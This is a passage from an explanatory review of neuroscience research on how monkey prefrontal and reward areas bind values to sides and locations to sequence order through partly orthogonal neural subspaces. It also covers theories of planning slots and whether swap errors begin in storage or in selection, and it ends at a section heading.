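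The evidence from larger models is less complete. Three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters became less accurate at picking which of two people was born closer to a given year as that year moved away from both birth dates. Two vision-language models had similar difficulty picking the shape closest to a cross. These results suggest that the models compare distant items poorly, but Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown the trade-off itself in such models.

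This trade-off is separate from the one that Johnston and colleagues describe. Nurisso and colleagues treat each stimulus as a whole and vary how far similarity extends, so their model has no features to pair incorrectly. Johnston and colleagues vary how alike the codes for the same value are at two positions. A population could keep left and right values in orthogonal subspaces while giving neighbouring values on each side very similar patterns. A decoder would then rarely swap a high offer with a low one, but it would often confuse two offers of nearly equal value. If the subspaces were parallel and the values very distinct, a decoder could identify both values exactly but could not determine which was on the left.

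## Monkey recordings of values bound to sides and items bound to order

Johnston and colleagues applied their theory to recordings from monkeys choosing between gambles and found that several brain areas represent the values of left and right offers along different but overlapping directions. In monkeys remembering a sequence of locations, other researchers found representations that were closer to fully orthogonal, with a separate plane of activity for each place in the sequence.

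### Two gambles on two sides

Six rhesus macaques chose between gambles for juice. Each gamble was a vertical bar on one side of a screen. Part of the bar was blue or green, which showed whether the prize was 165 or 240 microlitres, and the size of that part showed the chance of winning. The rest was red, which meant no reward. The first bar appeared for 400 milliseconds, and the second appeared on the other side after a 600-millisecond blank. After another blank, both bars returned, and the monkey chose one by looking at it.

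The monkeys liked risk, so Johnston and colleagues used each animal's choices to work out how much it valued each gamble. These subjective values predicted 87 to 95 per cent of choices. The monkeys picked the better gamble about 82 per cent of the time. In a version of the task where the bars didn't return, four monkeys still picked it about 80 per cent of the time, so they could compare the offers from memory.

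The recordings cover 929 neurons in five areas that respond to reward: the orbitofrontal, ventromedial prefrontal, pregenual cingulate and posterior cingulate cortices, and the ventral striatum. Two monkeys contributed neurons to each area. Most analyses pool neurons from different sessions and treat them as one population, because few sessions captured many neurons at once.

### How the code for value changes with side

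Johnston and colleagues fitted an equation to each neuron's firing rate:

rate = β₀ + β_V · value + β_S · side + β_I · value · side

Side is 1 for left and −1 for right, so the neuron's response has a slope with respect to value of β_V + β_I on the left and β_V − β_I on the right. Across the population, the β_V terms form m, the part shared by the two value directions, and the β_I terms form δ, the part that changes sign with the side.

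An equation with the interaction term best described 10 to 19 per cent of neurons, depending on the area. Most neurons showed no clear interaction, but many neurons can each contribute a little to δ.

Johnston and colleagues estimated the subspace correlation by correlating the neurons' left slopes with their right slopes. Noise lowers this correlation even when the two codes are identical. If half of the variation in the estimated slopes were noise, for example, two identical codes would correlate at only 0.5. To allow for this, they estimated a noise ceiling. They resampled the trials many times and correlated the left slopes from one resample with those from another, then did the same for the right slopes.

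In all five areas, the correlation between left and right was below this ceiling, both while an offer was on screen and during the delay that followed. It was also above zero in every area except the posterior cingulate. The value directions were therefore semi-orthogonal in four areas and hard to distinguish from orthogonal in the posterior cingulate.

However, the ceiling may be somewhat too high. Two resamples of the left trials have many trials in common, so they share some noise, whereas the left and right slopes come from different trials. Even identical codes could therefore fall below the ceiling.

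A second analysis avoids this problem by measuring the distances between the average responses to high and low offers on each side, using estimates that noise doesn't inflate on average. Johnston and colleagues split these distances into the linear and nonlinear parts of their theory. The nonlinear part was significantly above zero in every area except the ventral striatum. So both analyses suggest a code that could bind value to side in four areas, but they disagree about the ventral striatum.

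### Differences between areas

According to the formulas for the two kinds of error, the orbitofrontal, ventromedial and pregenual areas balance binding and generalisation fairly evenly. The ventral striatum favours generalisation, while the posterior cingulate, which had the largest share of neurons with an interaction, favours binding.

These differences are less certain than the general finding of partial overlap. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, the version first posted in 2022, analysed the same number of neurons in each area as the 2023 version but reported different results for three areas. The table shows which distances were significant in each version.

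| Area | Neurons | Neurons with interaction (%) | Linear distance (2022 / 2023) | Nonlinear distance (2022 / 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal | 242 | 12 | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Ventromedial prefrontal | 156 | 12 | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Pregenual cingulate | 255 | 10 | no / yes | no / yes |
| Posterior cingulate | 152 | 19 | no / yes | yes / yes |
| Ventral striatum | 124 | 13 | yes / yes | yes / no |

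In the 2022 version, the striatum could bind value to side and the pregenual cingulate could not. The 2023 version reversed these results.

Johnston and colleagues could check their predictions about generalisation directly by testing a decoder for the value of left offers on right offers. Its error rate was close to the predicted rate, and better than chance, in every area. They take this as indirect support for their predictions about misbinding. But misbinding depends on noise along a different direction, and on how much noise the neurons share. Shared noise can't be measured between neurons recorded in different sessions, so the predicted misbinding rates remain uncertain.

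The left and right directions also come from responses to one offer at a time. The monkeys never saw the two offers together until it was time to choose, and the misbinding formula assumes that the responses to two offers simply add.

The earlier version also tested whether the two value directions come from separate groups of neurons, which would form two clusters, one more sensitive to left value and one more sensitive to right value. There was no sign of two clusters in any area. Some neurons that contributed to both directions kept the same preferred value on both sides and changed only the strength of their response. About as many preferred different values on the two sides. This partly overturned an idea from the same researchers' previous work, that an offer's position changes how strongly a neuron responds to value but not which values it prefers.

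### Current and remembered offers

When the second offer appears, the monkey has to keep the first in mind. Johnston and colleagues could still decode the first offer's value then in every area except the ventral striatum. The correlation between the directions for the remembered and current values was well below the noise ceiling and not significantly different from zero. In the striatum, this low correlation could just mean that there was no remembered value to detect. In the other areas, it suggests that the two values have orthogonal codes.

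This code depends on whether the offer is current or remembered, not on whether it came first or second. The first and second offers had similar value codes while each was on screen, with no significant nonlinear distance between them in any area.

Johnston and colleagues were surprised to find full orthogonality here, because it gives up the benefits of a shared value code. They suggest orthogonality may help the monkey compare the offers. Their theory supports this, because a wider angle makes the difference between two values easier to read.

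But orthogonal codes for current and remembered values don't specify which side each offer was on. If the remembered offer was high and the current one is low, the monkey still has to know whether the high one was on the left or the right. Johnston and colleagues therefore compared the average activity in scenes that a misbinding error would confuse. The table compares other scenes to one in which a high offer on the left is followed by a low offer on the right.

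| Compared scene | What happens to the high offer | Areas that separate the scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Low right, then high left | Its time changes | All except the posterior cingulate |
| High right, then low left | Its side changes | Posterior cingulate and ventral striatum |
| Low left, then high right | Both change | All five |

In the orbitofrontal, ventromedial and pregenual areas, activity showed whether the first or second offer was better but didn't reliably show which side the better offer was on. These areas could still guide the choice if the circuits that read them also had information about which side came first, since all five areas separated the scenes in the last row. The evidence for binding to side is therefore weaker when the monkey has both offers in mind than when it has seen only one.

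### Do wrong choices come from misbinding?

If monkeys rely on these codes, activity should look misbound when they choose the worse offer. To test this, Johnston and colleagues used the 12 sessions with at least ten neurons recorded at once. They trained a decoder on activity after the second offer to tell whether the left or right offer was better, using only trials on which the monkey chose the better one. They then compared how strongly activity favoured the correct answer on bad-choice trials and on good-choice trials not used for training. As a control, they repeated the test with a decoder for whether the first or second offer was better. The table gives the p values for the difference between good and bad choices.

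| Area | Sessions | Left or right better | First or second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal | 6 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Posterior cingulate | 2 | < 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Pregenual cingulate | 4 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate areas, evidence for the correct side was weaker before bad choices. Johnston and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards the misbound scene. But the orbitofrontal result would not be significant after correction for six tests, and the posterior cingulate result comes from only two sessions. A t-test across two sessions can give a p value below 0.001 only if the two differences are almost identical, so it is a poor guide to what further sessions would show.

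A more serious difficulty is that the decoder may have learned to read the monkey's choice. On every training trial, the monkey looked towards the better offer, so the decoder could have used activity related to the coming eye movement to tell which side was better. On a bad choice, the monkey looked towards the worse offer, and this activity would push the decoder towards the wrong side even if the monkey had correctly remembered which value was on which side. It would affect the decoder for side more than the decoder for order, because the monkey moves its eyes to a side. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their task didn't separate an offer's position from the action that selects it.

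The 2022 version instead compared the subspace correlation with the rate of bad choices, which ranged from 13 to 18 per cent across sessions. Bad choices were more common when the subspaces were closer to parallel in the orbitofrontal (r = 0.21), posterior cingulate (r = 0.18) and pregenual cingulate (r = 0.15) areas. This relationship appeared only in the delay after an offer, not while the offer was on screen.

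These correlations are weak, with the largest accounting for only about 4 per cent of the variation in bad choices. The paper sometimes describes the data points as trials and sometimes as sessions, so it is unclear which they were. A correlation of 0.21 normally needs more than 100 independent observations to reach the reported p value of 0.009, but only 12 sessions met even the later version's looser requirement for the number of neurons. The 2023 version relies on the error-trial test instead.

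Johnston and colleagues also looked at pairs of offers that were both high or both low. Swapping the sides of two high offers barely changed the average activity, which suggests that the population doesn't bind each exact value firmly to its side. As weak binding would predict, monkeys made more bad choices with such pairs than with one high and one low offer, even when the difference in expected value was the same. But the monkeys didn't weigh probabilities evenly, so the same difference in expected value may not have seemed the same to them.

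All of these tests are correlational. A causal test would push activity along the direction that separates the two swapped scenes and check whether the monkey then chooses the other side.

### A plane for each place in a sequence

Binding to order is easier to study when the animal has to report every item. In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed two macaques sequences of two or three dots, each at a different one of six locations on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkeys had to look at the same locations in the same order.

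There are 120 possible sequences of three locations. The brain could have a separate pattern for each, or it could build every sequence from 18 components, one for each location at each rank (first, second or third). To find out which, Xie and colleagues imaged 3,609 neurons in one monkey's lateral prefrontal cortex and 1,716 in the other's, using a microscope to measure fluorescence that rises with calcium levels when neurons fire. They analysed the last second of the delay.

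For each rank, Xie and colleagues estimated the population's response to each of the six locations and found the plane that best captured the differences between them. In the first monkey, the three planes were nearly orthogonal. To measure their overlap, they projected the activity in one plane onto another and calculated the share of its variance that remained. For two lines, this share is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 25 per cent at 60 degrees and 3 per cent at 80. Little variance remained when they projected activity from one rank's plane onto another's, whereas two estimates of the same rank's plane, made from separate halves of the trials, overlapped heavily.

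Within each plane, the responses to the six locations formed a ring, in the same order as on the screen. The ring was largest for the first item and smallest for the third. A short equation describes the whole arrangement:

R = λ₁Q₁x(s₁) + λ₂Q₂x(s₂) + λ₃Q₃x(s₃)

Here x(s) is the position of location s on a flat ring that all ranks share, Q places that ring in the plane for a particular rank, and λ sets the ring's size. The model's similarity to the data was 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 for the three ranks, on a score with a maximum of 1.

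If the planes are exactly orthogonal, this equation describes a tensor product, up to a rotation of the axes of activity space. Locations are the fillers and ranks are the roles. Without the shared ring, orthogonal planes wouldn't make the code a tensor product. Xie and colleagues draw the same connection to Smolensky's scheme.

The second monkey gave a similar picture for sequences of two items, but the geometry was less clear for sequences of three.

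### What transfers and what doesn't

Xie and colleagues estimated these planes from averaged responses, pooling neurons from many separate patches of cortex. They therefore also trained decoders on single trials, using only neurons imaged together. They could decode the first location in 30 of 33 patches, and the second or third in 21. These decoders also suggested that the ranks occupy separate planes with little overlap.

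If memory builds sequences from reusable parts, a decoder for the second item should work whatever the other items are. Xie and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They left one sequence out of the training data and tested the decoder on it.
- They trained decoders on sequences of two items and tested them on sequences of three, and the reverse.
- They trained decoders on correct trials and tested them on trials where the monkey got that item right but others wrong. If the sequence was 1, 3, 6 and the monkey reported 2, 3, 5, for instance, the decoder for the second item should still find location 3.

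The decoders passed all three tests in some patches but not all. The monkey had already practised the sequences left out of the decoder's training, so these tests don't show how the code represents a sequence that is new to the animal. Xie and colleagues also leave open whether the same planes would hold other kinds of items, such as letters or numbers.

Decoders trained on locations at one rank performed poorly at another, as Johnston and colleagues' theory predicts for nearly orthogonal subspaces. The code generalises to new combinations of items because each plane stays the same whatever the others contain, but it doesn't let a single decoder recognise a location regardless of its rank. In the gambling task, by contrast, a decoder trained on left values decoded right values better than chance.

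The planes were also specific to the delay. Decoders trained on delay activity failed while the monkey was watching the dots or reproducing the sequence, but they worked on recordings of the same neurons from a different day, so the delay code was stable.

### Overlap and order errors

When the monkeys recalled a location at the wrong place in the sequence, they were usually off by one rank, and such errors were more common later in the sequence. Xie and colleagues link this pattern to the small remaining overlaps between the planes. The planes for neighbouring ranks overlapped more than those for the first and third ranks, and the second and third planes overlapped more than the first and second.

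The shrinking rings could contribute as well. If two items at ranks a and b change places, the activity moves a distance proportional to

√(λₐ² + λ_b² − 2cλₐλ_b)

where c is the cosine between the two planes, assumed to be the same for every location. A shorter distance makes the swap easier to mistake for the true sequence. As an illustration, suppose the three rings have radii of 1, 0.8 and 0.6.

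| Items that change places | All planes orthogonal | Neighbouring planes with a cosine of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| Second and third | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| First and third | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Smaller rings alone make late swaps easier than early ones. But they also make it easier to swap the first and third items than the first and second, whereas the monkeys more often swapped items in neighbouring ranks. A modest overlap between neighbouring ranks corrects this mismatch. Together, the two features could produce the monkeys' pattern of errors, though Xie and colleagues compared average geometry with average behaviour and did not show that a particular error came from a particular overlap.

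In their recordings from error trials, the rings were smaller and nearly undetectable. Memory may have lost the location, or it may have held different wrong locations on different trials, so that averaging blurred the ring. Only the second case could include misbinding, so these recordings don't show whether misbinding caused any of the errors.

### Why multiplying single neurons isn't enough

Botvinick and Watanabe proposed in 2007 that individual prefrontal neurons combine an item with its rank by multiplication. In this gain model, each neuron has a fixed preference for certain items, and an item's rank scales the neuron's response up or down. A neuron that prefers location 6, for example, might respond strongly when that location comes first and weakly when it comes third.

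This model has trouble producing orthogonal planes in a shared population. Describe neuron *i*'s preferred location by a vector aᵢ, and let its gain be gᵢ₁ at the first rank and gᵢ₂ at the second. Relative to its average, the neuron's response to a location x is then gᵢ₁(aᵢ·x) at the first rank and gᵢ₂(aᵢ·x) at the second. The dot product of the population's two responses is

Σ gᵢ₁gᵢ₂(aᵢ·x)²

If the gains are never negative, none of these terms is negative, so they can't cancel. The sum is then zero for every location only if no neuron responds at both ranks. Under this gain model, the planes can therefore be exactly orthogonal only if each rank has its own neurons.

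The recordings don't fit such a division. Xie and colleagues estimate that about 38 per cent of neurons contributed to the plane for the first rank, 34 per cent to the second and 32 per cent to the third. Some neurons contributed to only one plane. Those that contributed to several often preferred different locations at different ranks. One preferred location 6 at the first rank, locations 4 and 5 at the second, and locations 3 and 4 at the third. Shifts like this create negative terms that cancel the positive ones, as in the earlier two-neuron example.

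Some neurons behaved as the gain model predicts, with one preferred location and a different strength at each rank, but the model doesn't describe the whole population. Xie and colleagues conclude that the multiplication takes place across the population, with rank determining which plane the location's pattern occupies, and that a single neuron's preferred location can therefore change with rank. They saw similar shifts in the second monkey. Neurons that contributed strongly to a given rank weren't clustered in the cortex at any scale from about 10 to 500 micrometres.

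Later recordings support separate subspaces for different ranks. In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Tian, Chen and colleagues recorded electrical activity while monkeys recalled sequences forwards or backwards, and found such subspaces. That study shares several researchers with the first, but a group at MIT has reported a related result in a choice task. According to the Picower Institute, the group recorded hundreds of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two animals and found that the first and second options occupied more nearly perpendicular planes before the choice. After the choice, the brain sorted the options differently.

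Calcium imaging is too slow to rule out that timing also plays a role. Xie and colleagues note that synchrony or rapid replay of the items could exist alongside the planes.

### Why the prefrontal cortex might form slots

A brain could also remember a sequence by activating its items one at a time in a single population. According to two theories from 2026, separate subspaces, or slots, are useful because they let the brain plan.

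*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the brain plans by inferring which actions probably lie between a starting point and a goal. The model has a separate group of neurons for each possible action at each step. For a plan of three joystick moves, one group represents "up" as the first move, another represents "up" as the second, and so on. These groups exchange signals until they settle on a consistent plan. Because all the steps are active together, a change to the last move can alter the first. A network that represents one step at a time can't revise the first move this way, because it no longer represents that move when it reaches the last one.

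Earlier theorists called these subspaces "activation slots" in sequence memory. Donnarumma and colleagues extend the idea to planning and apply the same model to Xie and colleagues' task. With six locations at each of three steps, the model needs 18 groups of neurons, and it reproduces the three nearly orthogonal planes. This is weak evidence for the theory, because using separate groups for separate steps makes the planes nearly orthogonal from the start. The simulated planes also carry equal amounts of information, whereas the rings in the monkey data shrank with rank.

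*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how such slots could work together. In its "spacetime attractor", each neuron represents a location at a certain number of steps into the future. A neuron that represents being at the café in two steps excites neurons for places next to the café in one step and in three, and inhibits neurons for other places in two steps. The connections therefore encode which places are next to each other, and only possible routes form stable patterns. The first slot receives the animal's current location, and the later ones receive expected rewards. Activity then settles into a pattern representing a route that collects as much reward as possible.

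Separate slots are needed when rewards change over time. In Jensen and colleagues' example, someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four. The slot for two hours ahead can receive a reward signal for the restaurant, and the slot for four hours ahead can receive one for the cinema. A single population with one value for each place can't represent both appointments correctly. In simulations where rewards moved during a trial, the spacetime attractor performed much better than two standard learning methods that assign each location a single value.

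Jensen and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on planning tasks of this kind. The networks developed the same representations, dynamics and connections as the spacetime attractor. This is better evidence that slots are useful for planning than a model with slots built in, because the training didn't require slots. It doesn't show that monkeys form slots for the same reason. Xie and colleagues' monkeys only had to repeat a sequence, so the theory explains their slots only if their prefrontal cortex also uses its planning machinery for simple memory.

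Both theories explain why the same location would need a different code at each step. But separate groups of neurons would serve that purpose just as well as planes that share neurons, so neither theory explains why many of the monkeys' neurons took part in several planes and preferred different locations in each. The theories also concern steps in time, so they don't explain the partial overlap between left and right values.

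## Writing items into subspaces and selecting them again

Separate subspaces can preserve a pairing only if the brain writes each item into the right subspace, and they help an animal only if it later reads from the right one. A monkey remembering a sequence of locations has to store the second location in the plane for the second rank, then read from that plane to make its second response. A mistake at either step can produce a swap error, even if the planes are exactly orthogonal.

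### Matching features across separate codes

The brain often has to combine information that different areas hold about the same objects. Johnston and Freedman (2023), in *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli*, call this the assignment problem. Suppose two unfamiliar dogs are barking at once. Visual areas represent what each dog looks like and auditory areas represent each bark, but a person who wants to avoid the fiercer-sounding dog has to work out which bark belongs to which dog.

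If the two codes share no information, all N! ways to match N barks with N dogs are equally likely, so a guess contains at least one mistake with probability 1 − 1/N!. This probability is 50 per cent for two dogs, 83 per cent for three and over 99 per cent for five.

A shared feature makes the problem solvable. Vision and hearing both carry information about horizontal position, so the brain can choose the match that brings the seen and heard positions closest together overall. Errors occur when noise reverses the apparent order of two dogs in one code but not in the other. If the dogs are a distance δ apart, and the two codes estimate position with variances D_X and D_Y, the chance of an error is about

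Φ(−δ/√(2D_X)) + Φ(−δ/√(2D_Y))

Suppose vision locates a dog with a standard deviation of 1 degree and hearing with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Nearly all the errors come from hearing. With two dogs, the barks are matched to the wrong dogs 24 per cent of the time if the dogs are 5 degrees apart, 8 per cent at 10 degrees and 0.2 per cent at 20 degrees.

Sharing more features reduces these errors, but both codes then use neurons and spikes to represent the same information. Johnston and Freedman calculated this tradeoff for objects with eight features. With a large population and a strong signal, splitting the features between two or three overlapping areas gave a lower total error than keeping them in one area. With fewer neurons or a weaker signal, a single area did better. The differences were fairly small in both cases.

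Johnston and Freedman point out that the same problem arises between subspaces of a single population. If a population has one subspace for colour and an orthogonal one for shape, a decoder can read all the colours and all the shapes without crosstalk, but it can't match each colour to its shape unless both subspaces also carry something in common, such as location. Giving each feature its own subspace therefore recreates the factorised code, and orthogonal subspaces bind features only when each subspace belongs to an object or position.

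Johnston and Freedman also trained networks to solve the problem. The networks received two codes that shared one feature and had to output the correct pairs of the two unshared features. A network with no layers between input and output failed. The most accurate networks learned to build a code for all three features together and then drop the shared one, and their error rate was close to the theoretical minimum. In these networks, matching features reliably required an intermediate conjunctive code, even though the output omitted the shared feature.

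### Routing items by rank

In the sequence task, the brain has to turn "a dot at location 3" into "location 3, second in the sequence". Xie and colleagues couldn't follow this step because calcium imaging was too slow. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded electrical activity from 6,790 neurons in three monkeys (*Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*, 2024). The monkeys saw one, two or three dots. After a delay, they touched the same locations in the original order or, in separate sessions, in reverse.

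Each location first appeared in a sensory subspace that all ranks shared. A decoder read it there most accurately as the dot disappeared, and accuracy fell to chance about 300 milliseconds later. Slightly after appearing in the sensory subspace, the location also emerged in a separate subspace for its rank, where it stayed throughout the delay. On trials when an item's sensory code was clearer, its memory code tended to be clearer too, as expected if information passes from one subspace to the other. The subspaces were nearly orthogonal even though many neurons contributed to more than one.

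The backward task showed that the rank subspaces don't simply record when each item appeared. If the monkey sees locations a, b and c, it has to respond c, b, a, so b belongs in the second subspace, but if it sees only a and b, it has to respond b, a, so b belongs in the first. The monkeys didn't know how long each sequence would be, so they couldn't place b until they saw whether a third dot followed. In the recordings, two-item sequences entered their rank subspaces only once it was clear no third dot was coming. In three-item sequences, a and b entered slightly earlier than this reasoning predicts.

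In another experiment, a cue in the middle of the delay indicated whether two monkeys should use forward or backward order. After the cue, the subspace for the first dot on forward trials matched the one for the second dot on backward trials, and vice versa, so the items had apparently swapped places in memory.

Errors in the backward task suggest that routing sometimes fails. In about 70 per cent of order errors, the monkeys swapped the second and third items in their response. On these trials, a decoder could read the dots from the sensory subspace about as well as on correct trials. But during the delay before the response, each of the two locations was in the other's rank subspace. Chen and colleagues conclude that the monkeys had seen the dots correctly but put them in the wrong subspaces.

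This is better evidence of misbinding than the average error patterns in Xie and colleagues' study, because Chen and colleagues decoded individual trials. But they acknowledge that the rank subspaces may hold planned touches as well as memories. The monkeys knew before the delay whether to respond forwards or backwards, so the wrong arrangement could be a faulty plan based on a correct memory elsewhere in the brain.

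It is less clear what directs an item to its subspace. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, looked for a control signal in theta oscillations, rhythmic changes in the electrical field around neurons that repeat four to eight times a second. They analysed recordings from two monkeys remembering two dots. The strength of theta briefly varied with each dot's location, but in the same way whether the dot came first or second, so it couldn't by itself mark the order.

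The relationship between theta and individual neurons did depend on rank. Fang and colleagues measured how consistently each neuron fired at a particular phase of the theta waves recorded at other sites in the frontal cortex. Neurons that followed theta closely after the first dot tended to contribute more to the first rank's memory subspace, and the same was true of the second dot and the second rank's subspace. The pattern also appeared with three dots, and differences in firing rate didn't explain it. It was weaker on error trials, where it largely disappeared for the second dot.

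This differs from binding by synchrony, in which phase would mark an item's rank. Fang and colleagues found that neurons' preferred phases didn't differ significantly between ranks. They suggest instead that theta helps route an item into the right subspace, which then stores the pairing. But they didn't alter the oscillations, so the coupling could be a by-product of some other routing process.

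### Moving the selected item into a report subspace

Orthogonal storage also makes items harder to read, because a circuit trained on one position's subspace can't read the other's. In *Shared mechanisms underlie the control of working memory and attention* (2021), Panichello and Buschman found that the prefrontal cortex deals with this by moving the needed item into a subspace that the circuit can read.

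Two monkeys saw two coloured squares, one above the other. In the retrospective task, they remembered both colours for up to a second before a symbol cued them to report either the upper or the lower one. After another delay, they looked at the matching colour on a wheel. The wheel's rotation changed on every trial, so they couldn't plan the eye movement in advance. In the prospective task, the symbol came before the squares, so the monkeys could attend to the relevant square from the start.

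Panichello and Buschman sorted the colours into four groups and plotted the average response to each in three dimensions. The responses for each position lay close to a plane. The table compares activity just before the cue with activity just before the colour wheel appeared.

| Measure in the lateral prefrontal cortex | Before the cue | After the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the planes for selected upper and selected lower colours | 79.1° | 20.1° |
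| Correlation between responses to the same colour at the two positions | −0.067 | 0.139 |
| Area that the colours span in the other position's subspace | 35.2 | 94.0 |
| Angle between selected and unselected items (middle half of estimates) | 80.1–85.5° | 75.7–82.4° |

After the cue, a selected colour has a similar code whichever square it came from, so the circuit that guides the eye movement can read the same report subspace on every trial. The unselected colour stays nearly orthogonal to the selected one, which limits crosstalk. The population thus keeps the items separate only while their positions matter. In the prospective task, where the monkeys could select a square immediately, the planes were already only about 35 degrees apart soon after the squares disappeared.

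Any two planes through the same point in three dimensions share a line, so a large angle between them in a three-dimensional plot doesn't show that they are fully orthogonal. Panichello and Buschman also measured separation using the whole population. Before the cue, the colours spanned an area of 86.1 in their own position's subspace and 35.2 in the other position's. The separation was therefore substantial but incomplete, although noise may account for some of the area in the other position's subspace.

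The alignment after the cue was weaker when the monkeys reported colours inaccurately. This links the move to behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the monkeys failed to select any item or selected the wrong one.

### Where swap errors begin

Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, used recordings from these monkeys to test whether swaps begin in storage or in selection. Monkey E completed 11,131 trials in 13 sessions, and monkey W completed 9,865 in 10. A mixture model like the one used for human memory estimated how often the monkeys reported the right colour, the other square's colour or a random colour. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals.

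| Task | Monkey | Correct (%) | Swap (%) | Guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | E | 60–72 | 8–19 | 16–27 |
| Retrospective | W | 76–82 | 4–8 | 12–18 |
| Prospective | E | 65–78 | 10–22 | 9–18 |
| Prospective | W | 73–85 | 9–19 | 3–13 |

Alleman and colleagues pooled the 80 to 181 units recorded together in each session across frontal, parietal, motor and visual areas. (A unit is one neuron or a few neurons that the electrode can't separate.) They couldn't combine neurons from different sessions because swaps were too rare and the colour combinations too varied. Leaving out one area at a time had no consistent effect across the two monkeys, so the results don't show where in the brain swaps arise.

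The analysis of the first delay compares two possible patterns. Suppose the upper square is green and the lower one blue. A linear model predicts the activity for this arrangement and for the misbound one, with blue above and green below. The mixture model then describes each trial's activity. Leaving out a term for guesses, it is

P(activity) = (1 − sm) · P(activity | green above, blue below) + sm · P(activity | blue above, green below)

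Here s is the probability that the trial was a swap, given the monkey's response, and m is the probability that a swap trial has a misbound pattern. If s is 0.8 and m is 0.5, the model gives the misbound pattern a weight of 0.4. Using s avoids labeling each trial as definitely a swap or definitely correct. The value of m would be 1 if all swaps came from misbound storage and 0 if storage were always correct.

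After the cue in the retrospective task, the activity can be wrong in two ways. If the cue means "upper", the activity may represent the cue correctly but represent blue as the target, which Alleman and colleagues call misselection. Or it may represent the cue as "lower" and therefore blue as the target, which means the monkey misinterpreted the cue. The table shows how often swap trials had a wrong pattern of any kind, and how many sessions had a probability clearly above 0.25.

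| Period | Monkey E | Monkey W |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, before the cue | 0.30–0.58 (3 of 13 sessions) | 0.44–0.64 (2 of 10) |
| Retrospective, after the cue | 0.67–0.79 (12 of 13) | 0.74–0.88 (9 of 10) |
| Prospective, after the squares | 0.91–0.93 (13 of 13) | 0.89–0.91 (10 of 10) |

The evidence for misbinding before the cue is inconsistent, but the estimates lie near the middle of the scale, so they don't show that storage was correct either. In a second analysis, Alleman and colleagues fitted the linear model to trials that were probably correct, then placed each remaining trial on a line from the correct pattern (0) to the misbound one (1). In the half-second before the cue, the result was clearer for monkey E, whose swap trials were no closer to the misbound pattern than its correct trials were. Monkey W's swap trials were closer by 0.01 to 0.17, so some of its swaps may have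 begun in storage.

In the half-second after the cue appeared, neural activity on swap trials moved towards the misselected pattern in both monkeys, by 0.08 to 0.21 in monkey E and 0.05 to 0.22 in monkey W. Monkey W also showed signs of misinterpreting the cue. Alleman and colleagues conclude that most swaps arise during selection, after the items have been stored correctly.

Activity after the cue isn't enough to establish this. If memory had stored blue above and green below from the start, correctly selecting the upper item would also make blue the target and green the distractor, which is the same pattern that misselection produces. The conclusion depends on the weaker signs of misbinding before the cue. But Panichello and Buschman found that selection strengthens colour information in the prefrontal cortex, so a wrong pattern may be easier to detect after the cue. The mixture model also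 allows two wrong patterns after the cue but only one before it.

The prospective task gives stronger evidence for selection errors. The monkey had to remember only the cue until the squares appeared. Alleman and colleagues trained a decoder to identify the cue on correct trials and tested it on swap trials. Before the squares appeared, the decoder was as accurate on swap trials as on correct trials in monkey E, and 3 to 13 percentage points less accurate on swap trials in monkey W. After the squares appeared, accuracy on swap trials was 20 to 38 points lower in monkey E and 23 to 35 points lower in monkey W. At that stage, the decoder's output may have reflected which square the monkey attended to, not its memory of the symbol. Either way, the monkeys usually remembered the cue correctly until they had to use it.

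Forgetting doesn't explain the swaps well. Activity on swap trials didn't resemble activity on trials where the monkeys saw only one square. Educated guesses should also take longer than confident answers, but Monkey E responded equally quickly on swap and correct trials. Monkey W was up to 20 milliseconds slower on swaps, but removing its slow responses didn't change the results. *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* cites evidence that, in people, researchers could reconstruct the wrongly chosen location from memory activity, but not the cued one.

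### What wider angles can prevent

Orthogonal storage can't correct selection errors. If the cue means "upper" but the brain reads the lower subspace, it retrieves the wrong colour, even though orthogonality has removed the crosstalk between the two items.

The two sources of error combine in a simple way if they are independent. Let p be the chance of misbinding in storage and q the chance of selecting the wrong item. An animal that makes both mistakes still gives the right answer, so the chance of a swap is

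p + q − 2pq

In the earlier two-offer example, widening the angle from 60 to 90 degrees reduced misbinding from 2.3 to 0.2 per cent. If the animal also selects the wrong item 10 per cent of the time, the same change reduces swaps only from 11.8 to 10.2 per cent. Most of the possible improvement would have to come from better selection.

Selection still needs separate codes, because no cue can recover a pairing that the neural activity doesn't contain. Separation may also matter more for items that are close together. People swap these items more often, which Alleman and colleagues say selection errors don't clearly explain. They suggest that selection errors cause a baseline rate of swaps at every distance, while errors in the representation add more swaps between neighbours.

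Chen and colleagues found items in the wrong subspaces during the delay, whereas Alleman and colleagues found no consistent sign of this before the cue. The tasks may explain the difference. Monkeys reversing a sequence had to rearrange the items before the delay, while monkeys remembering colours didn't have to move anything until the cue appeared. In both studies, the clearest errors occurred as items moved from one subspace to another.

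We don't yet know how the brain controls these moves. Alleman and colleagues suggest that noise could disrupt the signals that rotate a subspace or strengthen the selected item. This noise needn't resemble the code for any colour or position, so a study that measures only the stored items could miss the cause of an error.

### Orthogonality without learning, and overlap that helps

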